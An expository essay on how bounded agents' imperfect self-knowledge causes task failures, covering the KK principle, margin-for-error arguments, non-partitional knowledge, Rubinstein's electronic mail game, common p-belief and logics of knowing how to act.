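# Bounded agents' imperfect self-knowledge and the task failures it causes

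## Ability, self-knowledge and task failure

An agent can fail at a task it is able to do because it is wrong or unsure about itself. For example, a student might skip an exam she could pass because she doubts her ability, or a man might put off a course of treatment he would have completed because he expects to abandon it halfway. Philosophers, economists, game theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what it takes for any system, living or artificial, to have beliefs and pursue goals) have built models relevant to such failures. The agents considered here are bounded, which means they have limited memory, computing time and information, so they cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, including what follows about themselves.

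### The unwritten report

Suppose an agent has a report to finish by noon tomorrow. The work has two steps. This evening the agent can prepare by reading the sources and making an outline, and tomorrow morning it can write. Preparing takes 4 units of effort, and to keep the arithmetic simple, writing takes none. The finished report is worth 10 in the same units, and anything less is worth nothing.

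Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns this evening to writing tomorrow if it prepares now. Preparing then has an expected value of 10*p* − 4, and going to bed has a value of 0, so the agent prepares only if *p* is above 0.4.

Now suppose that the agent would in fact write the report if it had the outline, since it would then have 10 to gain and nothing to lose. This evening, however, it remembers some wasted mornings and puts *p* at 0.3. It therefore expects to lose 1 by preparing, so it goes to bed, and in the morning there is no outline and no report. The agent was able to take both steps, and it wanted the report in the evening and in the morning alike. It missed a plan worth 6 only because it underestimated how likely it was to write.

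In this example, though, the estimate only had to fall on the same side of 0.4 as the true value. An agent that puts *p* at 0.5 when the truth is close to 1 is badly wrong about itself but still prepares. A small error that crosses the threshold can therefore do more damage than a large one that does not.

### Bounded agents, abilities, intentions and temporal selves

The idea of a bounded agent goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. He wanted to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with a kind that fits the information and computing power real organisms have, according to the entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

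The entry *Abilities* (2010) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, and distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet has both the general and the specific ability to serve, but when she is miles from any court she has only the general one. In the report example, the agent has the general ability to write reports, and tonight's choice determines whether the agent will also have the specific ability to write this one tomorrow.

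On the most prominent analysis of ability, someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. This fits most cases, but it has well-known counterexamples. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. The analysis counts him as able to take one, because he would take it if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose. The analysis also counts a good golfer who tries and misses an easy putt as unable to make it, though she presumably had the ability. Jaster's recent proposal handles the golfer by saying that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act. Lehrer's case suggests a further condition, that the agent can form the intention at all. Because this condition uses the word "can", it makes the definition circular, but the result is good enough for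 sorting cases. In this sense, the agent with the report has the ability to do both steps.

Here, "intention" means an intention for the future, such as the intention to write tomorrow. On one view, such an intention is more than the agent's strongest desire because it involves a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) traces this view to Michael Bratman, among others.

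It also helps to treat the agent at each time as a separate decision-maker, or temporal self. The evening self chooses whether to prepare, and the morning self chooses whether to write. This way of describing the choices doesn't assume that a person is really made up of such selves. The post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* calls them "temporal instances" and gives an example very close to the unwritten report. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and would do better to go to bed early and work well the next day. He stays up late because he doesn't believe that his future selves will work hard, even if he goes to bed early for their sake.

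### Four things an agent can fail to know about itself

An agent may not know what it can do, what it intends, what it will do, or whether its own reasoning is reliable. It can have one of these kinds of self-knowledge and lack another, and later in this report it matters which kind a given model is about.

The evening self in the example may be quite sure that it *can* write tomorrow and still doubt that it *will*. A case from the literature on intention involves doubt about ability itself. A man recovering from paralysis is not sure that he can clench his fist. He tries it behind his back, under anaesthetic, and the fist closes. He seems to have done just what he intended without believing that he was doing it.

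Agents also sometimes fail to do what they intend. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing that he is forgetful, does not believe that he will. Many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and some of them reply that the forgetful man merely intends to *try*. But as the same entry points out, a man who knows he forgets things may not believe that he will even try. A more promising reply is that belief comes in degrees and that forming an intention makes an agent more confident than it would otherwise be. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the report example, since an intention to write might raise *p* from 0.2 to only 0.35, which is still too low.

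Agents can also fail to know their own intentions, most simply by forgetting them. A person who wakes up to find a note in their own handwriting, "archive, 9 a.m.", and cannot remember what it was for has lost an intention they had when they wrote it.

Predicting one's own conduct is awkward in a way that the other three are not, because the agent also decides what it is predicting, such as tomorrow's writing. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a tension between two attractive ideas. One is that an agent should view a choice as its own to make, and so ask only what the right choice would be. The other is that people know they are prone to procrastination and errors of judgement, and managing oneself responsibly often requires predicting when these will happen.

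An agent can also be unsure how reliable its own reasoning is. The entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but she now has some reason to lower her confidence and check her work. It is unclear how much she should lower it, and the answer may depend on who raises the doubt. If a known practical joker tells you with a smirk that you have swallowed a hallucinogen, you may carry on as before.

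Doubt of this sort also raises a logical difficulty that doubt about one's driving does not. Roy Sorensen called someone an "anti-expert" about a claim if she either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. If she knows that she believes the claim, she cannot consistently think herself an anti-expert about it. The first alternative requires the claim to be false, which contradicts her belief, and the second requires her not to believe it, which contradicts her knowledge of what she believes. The same problem arises if she knows that she does not believe the claim. Other people can consistently call her an anti-expert, but she cannot agree with them, however good the evidence, without giving up either consistency or knowledge of her own beliefs.

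### Telling self-ignorance from other causes

An unfinished report is weak evidence of any of this, because it has at least three other possible causes. The agent may have been unable to write the report, for example because the sources were in a language it could not read. Its preferences may have changed overnight, so that by morning it no longer cared about the report, or cared more about staying in bed (economists call one systematic version of this present bias). Or it may have had bad luck, such as a power failure after it had prepared and sat down to write.

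Most of these cases can be told apart by asking whether the agent would have succeeded if it had known the truth about itself. In the original example it would have, because the evening self prepares if it learns that it would write, and the report then gets done. If the agent could not read the sources, knowing this would have saved it the 4 units of preparation, but there would still be no report. The same is true of an agent whose morning self will not want to write, provided that its only options are preparing and not preparing. The agent in the power cut already knew everything relevant about itself.

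"The truth about itself" has to mean facts about the agent's abilities, intentions, dispositions and reasoning, and exclude how things happen to turn out. Otherwise the golfer missed his putt because he didn't know he would miss it, and every failure becomes a failure of self-knowledge. It also matters which truth the agent receives. The evening self's forecast that it would not write the next day looks correct afterwards, since the agent did not write. But it was wrong about whether it would write if it prepared. Telling the evening self only that it will not write tomorrow would reinforce that mistake.

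Causes can also combine. Suppose the agent will prefer sleep to work in the morning, does not foresee this the evening before, and has an alarm clock that would get it up and working. If it had known that its preference would change, it would have set the alarm and finished the report. The change of preference and the agent's ignorance of it were both necessary for the failure, so calling either one *the* cause would be arbitrary. A "yes" to the question therefore shows that self-ignorance made a difference, but not that it acted alone.

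Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent would have succeeded had she known the truth about herself. Philosophers who discuss whether intentions are beliefs sometimes imagine a person who can leap a great chasm only if she believes that she can. She has no evidence of her ability, but the belief itself would ensure success. Suppose she doubts and never jumps. Given her doubt, the truth is that she would fall, and knowing this would not get her across. But had she believed she could make the leap, her belief would have been true, and she would have crossed. Asking whether she would have succeeded had she known the truth presupposes that the fact about her stays the same while her knowledge changes, and here the fact depends on what she believes. It is unclear whether anyone can acquire a belief in this way, or whether doing so would be rational, but milder versions of the case don't seem far-fetched.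 If the morning self writes only when it wakes up confident, and its confidence carries over from the night before, then whichever the agent believes that night, "I will write" or "I will not write", will come true.

### Why idealised models leave the problem out

In the standard economic model of choice, the agent has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can solve whatever optimisation problem results. Most formal models of judgement and decision add logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already accepts. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated how odd this is with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

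When such an agent faces the report, it knows that its morning self will want the 10 and will choose rationally. It deduces that its morning self will write if given an outline, so *p* is 1 and it prepares. A value of 0.3 cannot arise. One can set *p* to 0.3 by hand and have the agent treat its own morning conduct as a chance event, like tomorrow's weather, and for some purposes that is enough. But the model then contains no account of where the number came from or why it was wrong.

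In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, trace the problem to the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment. They wrote with the design of AI systems in mind, but their argument applies to any physical agent. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his mind and play well without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and could not fit inside her head.

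An agent in Emmy's position has to model its future self as part of the environment, using whatever capacity it can spare. A coarse model is often reasonable. Someone driving to a new city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their later self, trusting that self without being able to predict exactly what it will do. A logically omniscient agent does not need this kind of trust because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, knowing that its future actions will be rational amounts to knowing which optimal policy they will follow.

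The argument rules out only a *complete* self-model, and the agent with the report just needs to know whether *p* is above 0.4. Being part of the environment explains why the agent has to estimate its own conduct instead of deducing it. It does not explain why the estimate would be wrong and stay wrong, which has different causes in different cases.

The agent has not necessarily reasoned badly, either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists argue that complete consistency is the wrong standard for humans, since no human could check all of her beliefs for consistency. One could say the same about complete self-knowledge. An evening self that honestly puts *p* at 0.3 makes the right choice, given that estimate, when it goes to bed.

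### Two tools: a knowledge operator and equilibrium

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, adds to ordinary logic an operator K, read as "the agent knows that". If W stands for "if I prepare, I will write", then KW means that the agent knows W. KW implies W, because only truths can be known, but W does not imply KW. In the case of the unwritten report, W is true and KW is false. "Not KW" also differs from "K not-W", since an agent that does not know that it would write need not know, or even believe, that it would not. The example does not strictly require knowledge, as any probability above 0.4 would be enough. The advantage of K is that it can be applied repeatedly. KKW means that the agent knows that it knows W, and a separate K for each temporal self lets one write down what the evening self knows about what the morning self knows.

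The other tool comes from game theory. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors the players are in equilibrium when each picks every move with probability 1/3, because neither can then do better by playing differently. With temporal selves as the players, the report becomes a small game in which both selves care about the same total:

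| | Morning self writes | Morning self does not write |
|---|---|---|
| **Evening self prepares** | 6 | −4 |
| **Evening self does not prepare** | 0 | 0 |

Preparing and writing is an equilibrium, since either self would lower the total by deviating. Doing neither is also an equilibrium, because preparing lowers the total from 0 to −4 if the morning self is not going to write, and writing gains nothing if the evening self has not prepared. This second equilibrium is worse for both selves, but it depends on holding the morning self's choice fixed. A morning self that found an outline on the desk would write, so the bad equilibrium lasts only as long as the evening self does not count on that.

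## What common knowledge with oneself means

Common knowledge is normally something a group has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An agent stuck in the bad equilibrium of the report game might seem to lack common knowledge with itself.

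"Common knowledge with oneself" has no settled definition and can mean two different things. In the first sense, an agent at a single time knows something, knows that it knows it, knows that it knows that it knows it, and so on. In the second, an agent's selves at different times have common knowledge with each other. For example, the evening self and the morning self both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. An agent can have common knowledge with itself in the first sense but not the second.

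### One self at one time

The KK principle, also called positive introspection, is that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. If it is true, a single agent that knows a claim *p* has all the higher levels of knowledge too, because the principle takes us from K*p* to KK*p*, then from KK*p* to KKK*p*, and so on. On this reading, an agent that knows *p* can lack common knowledge of it with itself only if KK is false, because at the first missing level there is something the agent knows without knowing that it knows it.

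Logicians check claims like these in models made of possible worlds. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013) uses the standard kind, which has a set of worlds and a relation specifying, for each world, which worlds the agent there cannot rule out. The agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every world it cannot rule out. KK holds in such a model exactly when the relation is transitive, meaning that if the agent in *x* cannot rule out *y*, and in *y* it could not rule out *z*, then in *x* it cannot rule out *z* either. To know that it knows *p*, the agent needs *p* to be true in every world it can reach in one or two steps of the relation. If the relation is transitive, every world it can reach in two steps can also be reached in one, so *p* is true in all of them whenever the agent knows *p*.

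Williamson's smallest counterexample to KK has three worlds in a row and an agent that cannot tell neighbouring worlds apart. For the report, *x* could be a world where the agent is firmly disposed to write if it prepares, *y* one where it is only weakly disposed but would still write, and *z* one where it would not. In *x* the agent can rule out *z*, so it knows that it would write. But it cannot rule out *y*, where it would not know this because it could not rule out *z*. So in *x* it knows that it would write without knowing that it knows. If the three worlds start out equally likely, the probability in *x*, on the agent's evidence, that it knows is only 1/2. If *y* is replaced with nine worlds that all look alike to the agent, the probability falls to 1/10. Williamson shows that it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

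None of this stops the agent from writing its report. On its evidence, the probability that it would write is 1 in *x* and 2/3 in *y*. Both are above 0.4, so it prepares. Failing to know that it knows would hurt only an agent that required more, such as one that acted on a belief only when it was sure the belief was knowledge.

An older case against KK comes closer to a real failure. A candidate in a history exam thinks he is guessing, but his answers are right because of lessons he has forgotten he had. Perhaps he knows the answers without knowing that he knows them, and he might leave the page blank if wrong answers lost marks. Williamson concedes that one can deny that the candidate knows any history, so he prefers an argument that doesn't depend on how we judge such cases.

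### The margin-for-error argument

Williamson's best-known argument against KK is about a short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, who is looking at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it has some height, but he cannot judge the height to the nearest inch. The argument has four premises:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. For every whole number *i*, Magoo knows that if the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, then he does not know that it is not *i* inches tall. (His eyes cannot exclude a height one inch from the true one, and he is aware of this.)
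3. Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
4. If Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.

By premises 1 and 4, Magoo knows that he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By premise 2, he knows that he would not know this if the tree were 1 inch tall. Premise 3 lets him combine these, so he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. He can repeat the steps from 1 inch to conclude that it is not 2 inches tall, and after 666 rounds he knows that it is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so at least one premise must be false. Premise 1 is hard to deny, and premise 2 looks like a plain description of bad eyesight. Premise 3 is an idealisation, but Magoo could carry out these small deductions one at a time. Williamson rejects premise 4, which is KK.

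Premise 2 is based on the idea that knowledge requires a margin for error. To know something, you have to be right both in your actual situation and in situations too similar for you to tell apart from it. The same could be true of an agent's knowledge of itself. Suppose the report takes 60 minutes to write, and the agent can work for 100 minutes but can judge its stamina only to within 10. Then it knows that it will last 60 minutes only if it would last at least 70. To know that it knows, it must be able to last 80, and each further level adds another 10. At 100 minutes, the agent has four levels of knowledge and lacks the fifth. Common knowledge with itself requires every level, so the agent lacks it, even though it knows that it can finish and would have 40 minutes to spare.

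KK's defenders have disputed different parts of the argument. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, once properly stated, no longer supports the case against KK. One way to understand this objection is to separate what Magoo can see from what he can deduce. He plausibly cannot tell by looking that the tree is not one inch shorter than it is. But after the first round he also relies on deduction, and a limit on his eyesight is not automatically a limit on what he can work out. A defender of the argument could reply that his deductions all start from the same blurry look at the tree, so they cannot be more precise than that look.

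Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that margin-for-error principles do not govern all inexact knowledge. The problem arises when the quantity in question has the same value in all the close cases. This could matter for self-knowledge. If an agent's habit of writing in the morning is so fixed that it could not easily have been weaker, a vague sense of the habit might be safe from error without any margin.

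The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK more directly. As Harvey Lederman's thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* explains their view, to believe something is to carry information about it, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. On this view, a state that carries information also carries the information that it does so, which makes knowing and knowing that one knows the same state. On Stalnaker's account, if the agent's best guess about its stamina is 100 minutes, with a range of 10 minutes either way, it knows that it will last between 90 and 110 minutes as long as the true figure falls in that range. It would know this even if the true figure were barely above 90, which a margin-for-error requirement rules out. This disagreement seems to me to matter little for this report, since both accounts agree that an agent with 100 minutes of stamina knows it can last 60.

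### Not knowing that one does not know

KK covers only what an agent knows, so an agent with perfect positive introspection can still fail to recognise its own ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and the dog that did nothing in the night. If there had been an intruder, the dog would have barked, and both Holmes and Watson would have known. The dog didn't bark, and Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't notice the silence and still considers both possibilities open. Watson doesn't know that there was an intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know this. If he knew that he didn't know, he could infer that the dog hadn't barked.

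Holmes's knowledge divides the worlds into separate groups, called a partition, and he can always tell which group he is in. Watson's knowledge doesn't form a partition because the sets of worlds he considers possible overlap. When there is an intruder, he considers only that world possible, but when there isn't, he considers both worlds possible. Economists and logicians call this non-partitional knowledge.

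An agent can miss evidence about itself, as Watson misses the dog's silence. Suppose the agent feels dread on every evening before a morning when it would fail to write, and on no others. It has failed on 70 per cent of mornings. Tonight it feels no dread, but it doesn't notice the absence, so it keeps *p* at 0.3 and goes to bed. If it had noticed, it would have raised *p* to 1. It loses the report because of a defect in its self-knowledge, even though whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

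Missed inferences can also make information harmful. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) describes an agent facing three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 in *b* and loses 1 otherwise. In *b* the agent knows the state. In *a* it rules out only *c*, and in *c* it rules out only *a*, because it never reasons that it would have known if the state were *b*. It compares the probabilities of the states it hasn't ruled out, so it always finds *b* the most likely and always bets, losing 1/7 on average. With no information at all it would have declined. Geanakoplos proves that extra information is guaranteed not to hurt only if the agent never rules out the truth, has positive introspection, and has nested possibilities, meaning that any two sets of states it might be left with either don't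 overlap or one contains the other. The betting agent fails the last condition. Watson meets all three, so his information can't hurt him, but he gets less out of it than Holmes would.

Geanakoplos adds that an agent aware of its errors would correct them and end up with a partition. It is therefore puzzling how an agent that makes such errors could know its own limits. Liu's *Two Tales of Epistemic Models* develops this problem through a conversation. Ann has positive introspection, but there is a claim she does not know, and she does not know that she does not know it. Bill asks her whether she knows it. Ann answers only when she knows her answer is true, so she stays silent. Bill knows what kind of reasoner she is, and infers from her silence that she does not know the claim, because otherwise she would have said yes. If Ann also knew what kind of reasoner she was, she could draw the same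 inference from her own silence. She would then know that she did not know the claim, and would no longer be that kind of reasoner. So in the standard models, an agent like Ann cannot know its own epistemic limits.

Liu takes this as a limit on the models, in which a theorist can describe a fact about the agent that the agent cannot coherently learn. It is not a limit on people, because the puzzle assumes that Ann draws the relevant consequence as soon as she has the premises. A bounded agent can know that it tends to overlook the absence of dread and overlook it again tonight.

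### Several selves and a missing note

Flawless introspection at each moment doesn't give an agent common knowledge among its temporal selves. Suppose the evening self knows that a client still wants a report, and leaves a note saying so for a morning self that will remember nothing of the evening. If the note survives, the morning self knows that the client wants the report and that the evening self knew it. But the evening self can't be sure that the note will survive, so it doesn't know that the morning self will know. This can happen even if each self satisfies KK. The Stalnaker–Greco defence of KK doesn't help, as Lederman points out, because two parties can share a hundred levels of knowledge without having the information needed for the hundred-and-first.

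Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, seems to show that coordination can fail even when the missing level of knowledge is very remote. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one, and the risky one succeeds only if both choose it in the right circumstances. One player learns whether the circumstances are right. If they are, her computer sends a message to the other player's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message fails to arrive. Each player then sees a count of messages and chooses an action. Rubinstein proved that there is only one equilibrium in which the informed player chooses the safe action when the circumstances are wrong, and in that equilibrium both players always choose the safe action, however many messages got through.

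A morning self cannot send a confirmation back to the night before, so a version for temporal selves needs machines to exchange confirmations. Suppose the client cancels two times out of three, and the evening self learns whether he has. If he has not, the evening self's tablet sends a note to the phone the morning self will check on waking. The two devices then send confirmations back and forth within seconds until one is lost. Each message, including the first note, has a 0.1 probability of being lost. The tablet shows the evening self its message count before that self decides whether to prepare, and the phone shows the morning self its own count the next day. If the client wants the report and both selves work, each gains 6. A self that works alone, or on a cancelled report, loses 8. A self that rests gets 0 whatever the other does.

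If the client has cancelled, the evening self rests. A morning self that finds no note thinks it about 95 per cent likely that the client has cancelled, so it rests too.

If the evening self's tablet has sent the note and received nothing back, either the note went missing (probability 0.1) or the note arrived and the confirmation went missing (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the note went missing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case the morning self will rest. Even if the morning self is certain to work in the other case, the expected value of preparing is only 0.47 × 6 − 0.53 × 8, or about −1.4, so the evening self rests.

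Now suppose the morning self's phone has received only the first note. Either the phone's confirmation was lost, and the evening self rested for the reason just given, or the confirmation arrived and the tablet's reply was lost. The odds are the same as before, so the morning self rests. That gives an evening self with one confirmation a reason to rest, which gives a morning self with two messages the same reason, and so on. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but the argument holds however many arrive. After seventeen messages, both selves know that the client wants the report and know a great deal about each other's knowledge of it, but both still rest.

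The agent would do better without confirmations. If the tablet sends a single note and the morning self works whenever it finds one, preparing is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.6 to the evening self. But if the devices are supposed to confirm, the evening self's confidence that the note arrived falls from 0.9 to 0.47 when a confirmation is missing.

### What has to stay hidden

The argument fails if the morning self sees the outline before it decides. The evening self would not prepare for a client who had cancelled, so a morning self that finds an outline on the desk can infer that the evening self has prepared and that the client wants the report, and it writes. The evening self foresees this and prepares without sending any message. It needs to know that the morning self will find the outline and understand what it is for, but it needs no further levels of knowledge.

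The regress applies only if the morning self cannot tell whether the evening self has prepared. This could happen if the outline were at an office an hour away and the morning self had to decide at home whether to make the trip. The morning self must also have no independent way to find out whether the client wants the report. Otherwise a missing note would not suggest a cancellation, and the first step of the argument would fail. Neither self can see the other's count.

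There must also be no known last message. Lederman recalls Rubinstein's own result that the players can coordinate in equilibrium if both are certain that the exchange will stop after some fixed number of messages, and messages are reliable enough. A person leaving notes by hand before a deadline can reply only a limited number of times, so exchanges between temporal selves would often have a known last message.

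The payoffs also have to be unusual. In Rubinstein's game, the loss from acting alone is larger than the gain from success. In the original report example, the agent stood to gain 6 or lose 4. If the morning self works whenever it has a note, an evening self that has had no confirmation can expect 0.47 × 6 − 0.53 × 4, or about 0.7, from preparing. It prepares because its 0.47 chance of success is above the threshold of 0.4.

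If both selves care about the same total, as they did in the original example, lost confirmations do not make always resting the only equilibrium, even with a loss of 8. In the mail game, a player who stays safe loses nothing when the other acts alone. Lederman notes that real losses are seldom so one-sided, since a friend who misses a meeting also suffers for it later. Temporal selves that share a total are an extreme case, because if the evening self rests while the morning self works, the loss of 8 counts against both. An evening self without a confirmation then expects −1.4 from preparing and 0.47 × −8, or about −3.8, from resting, so it prepares. More generally, any joint plan with the highest expected total is an equilibrium, because neither self can raise that total by changing its own part. Always resting cannot be such a plan, since acting on a single note already gives a positive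 total, but it can still be an equilibrium if each self expects it of the other.

### Coordinating without common knowledge

Probably no one ever has common knowledge of much, yet people coordinate all the time. If two generals exchanged seventeen messages agreeing to attack, their king would not excuse them for staying in camp for lack of an eighteenth. Lederman gives this as one reason to think that common knowledge does not explain coordination. He reports that people who play the electronic mail game in experiments often coordinate on the better outcome, though less often than people who share information openly.

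Lederman's explanation is that people roughly estimate how many messages the other person would need before acting, and then act on that estimate. Some also consider what the other person expects them to do, but few go much further. A general needs only enough confidence that the other will attack. If an angel separately and truthfully told each general that the other would attack, both would have good reason to attack, even though neither knew what the other had heard. Similarly, an evening self with reliable evidence that the morning self will write has reason enough to prepare.

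Lederman argues that common knowledge can fail outside the mail game, even about things in plain view. In his example, two game show contestants look at a tree and each other's faces. If the tree is more than 6 inches tall and both press a button, they win $1,000,000. Anyone who presses alone pays $10,000. The tree is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so they should obviously press. Suppose each can judge the tree's height to within 6 inches and the other's best guess to within 1 inch of their own. If your guess is exactly right, you know that the tree is at least 5 feet 4 inches tall. You know only that your partner knows it is at least 5 feet 3, and only that your partner knows that you know it is at least 5 feet 2. After about sixty levels, the guaranteed height is down to 6 inches. Both contestants satisfy KK in Lederman's model, so his argument doesn't rely on Williamson's margin for error.

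A simpler worry is that if knowing requires certainty, two parties lose common knowledge as soon as either has the slightest doubt that the other heard and understood. This is because when two parties have common knowledge of something, each knows that they do. Temporal selves seem worse off than people in a room, since they are never present at the same time and so can't watch each other take anything in.

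Greco draws the opposite lesson, arguing that because the social sciences rely on common knowledge, we should be suspicious of arguments against KK that would make common knowledge impossible. Lederman replies that the social sciences' models are idealisations, so using them doesn't show that people have common knowledge, just as treating planets as points in physics doesn't show that planets have no size.

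A less drastic response keeps the structure of common knowledge but drops the requirement of certainty. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed common *p*-belief, in which everyone believes something with probability at least *r*, everyone believes with probability at least *r* that everyone does, and so on. Here *r* is a chosen standard of confidence, renamed from *p* to distinguish it from the evening self's estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions their work among weaker notions that are more plausible where strict common knowledge seems unattainable.

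Doubt need not build up from level to level. In the earlier example, a single note arrives with probability 0.9. Whenever it arrives, the evening self is 90 per cent confident that it did and the morning self is certain, so both are at least 90 per cent confident. Anyone who is 90 per cent confident that the note arrived must then be at least 90 per cent confident that both selves are at least 90 per cent confident of it, and the same step can be repeated for every higher level. So when the note arrives, the selves have common 0.9-belief that it did, which is far above the 0.4 that the evening self needs in the original example.

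The same idea explains why the confirmations helped so little. When each message has a 0.1 chance of going missing, the first note to arrive creates common belief at a level of about 0.47, and further confirmations can't raise it. If a self loses 8 by working alone and gains 6 by working together, it should work only if the other self is at least 8/14 likely to work, or about 0.57, so 0.47 is too low. If it loses only 4 by working alone, the threshold falls to 0.4, and one note is enough.

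## Knowing what one is able to do

Suppose an agent is standing in front of a safe with a three-digit code. It can work the keypad, and it knows that one of the 1,000 possible codes opens the safe. So it knows that one of the actions available to it would open the safe, but it doesn't know which one. If it has only one attempt, it will almost certainly fail.

The safe's code determines which of the agent's actions would succeed, so an agent that doesn't know the code doesn't fully know what it can do, even though the code doesn't look like a fact about the agent.

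### Knowing that there is a way and knowing the way

The operator K from epistemic logic makes the difference visible:

- K(there is a code *c* such that entering *c* opens the safe)
- There is a code *c* such that K(entering *c* opens the safe)

Only the first line is true of the agent. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* (knowing that some code works) and the second *de re* (knowing of some particular code that it works).

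Early research on planning in artificial intelligence mostly assumed that the planner knew everything relevant. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that a real agent has to check whether it has the information needed to carry out a plan, as well as whether the plan's physical prerequisites are met. In Moore's theory, an agent can bring about a result if there is a particular action that the agent knows would achieve it. Knowing only that some action would achieve it is not enough.

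The definition doesn't require the agent to know the code, because "action" can cover a whole procedure. If the safe allows unlimited attempts and each takes six seconds, the agent can try all 1,000 codes in 100 minutes, and it knows that this works. So it can open the safe by noon if it starts at ten, but not if it starts at 11.45. If the code is on a slip of paper in the desk, the agent can read the slip and enter whatever is written there.

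### Uniform strategies

Logicians met the same problem. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which describes what agents can bring about no matter what others do. A strategy in this logic is a rule that assigns an action to every state of the world. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge later added knowledge operators, but in the combined logic an agent could still count as able to do something without knowing how to do it. *Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, illustrates this with a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who doesn't know it. If the robber enters a wrong code, the vault door shuts and traps him. Under the logic, he is still able to open the safe, because the rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, always works.

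The robber can't follow this rule because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is. Logicians therefore restrict strategies to uniform ones, which prescribe the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart.

This restriction isn't enough on its own. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber even knows that some strategy of this sort works, but he doesn't know which. Jamroga and van der Hoek proposed that ability should require knowing the winning strategy, and Jamroga and Ågotnes separate four levels, each of which implies the ones after it:

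1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works and knows that this strategy works. The banker is in this position.
2. The agent knows that some uniform strategy works but may not know which. This is the robber during lunch.
3. Some uniform strategy works, but the agent may not know that there is one. The robber would be here if he suspected, wrongly, that the keypad was broken.
4. The agent might happen to act in a way that works, although no uniform strategy guarantees it. This is the robber before the banker has chosen a code.

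The robber moves from level 4 to level 2 by waiting for the banker to choose, but gets no closer to the money. Only level 1 makes it reasonable to expect an agent who wants the safe open to open it.

The logics differ in how they express level 1. Ågotnes put the names of actions into the formulas, so for a single step one can write "for some action, the agent knows that doing it brings about the result", much as Moore did. For longer plans, Jamroga and Ågotnes evaluated a claim at a whole set of states. The agent has what they call constructive knowledge if one strategy works from every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one.

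*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) uses three operators: K for knowing, S for having a strategy and H for knowing how. In the paper's example, an agent comes to a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she can't tell which is which. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity (S) and knows she has one (KS), but she doesn't know how to get there (not H).

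### Keeping the plan from one step to the next

Naumov and Tao then add an earlier choice, in which the agent turns left or right at a crossroads and comes to a fork either way. The left road at the fork leads to prosperity if she turned left, and the right road does if she turned right. The two forks look alike. At the crossroads she knows that going left twice will get her to prosperity. But Naumov and Tao's agents know only what they can tell from their present state, so at the fork she has forgotten which way she turned and is back in the original predicament. She knew how to reach a fork where one of the roads leads to prosperity, but not how to reach a place where she would know which road to take.

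An agent without recall therefore needs the know-how again at every step. A note in her pocket reading "left" would supply it. A fixed habit of turning left would also work, because it gets her to prosperity even though she can't tell at the fork that it is working. She gets stuck only if she stops to ask which road to take. She can't infer the answer from her own good sense, because "right, then right" would have been just as sensible. A later section returns to agents with imperfect recall.

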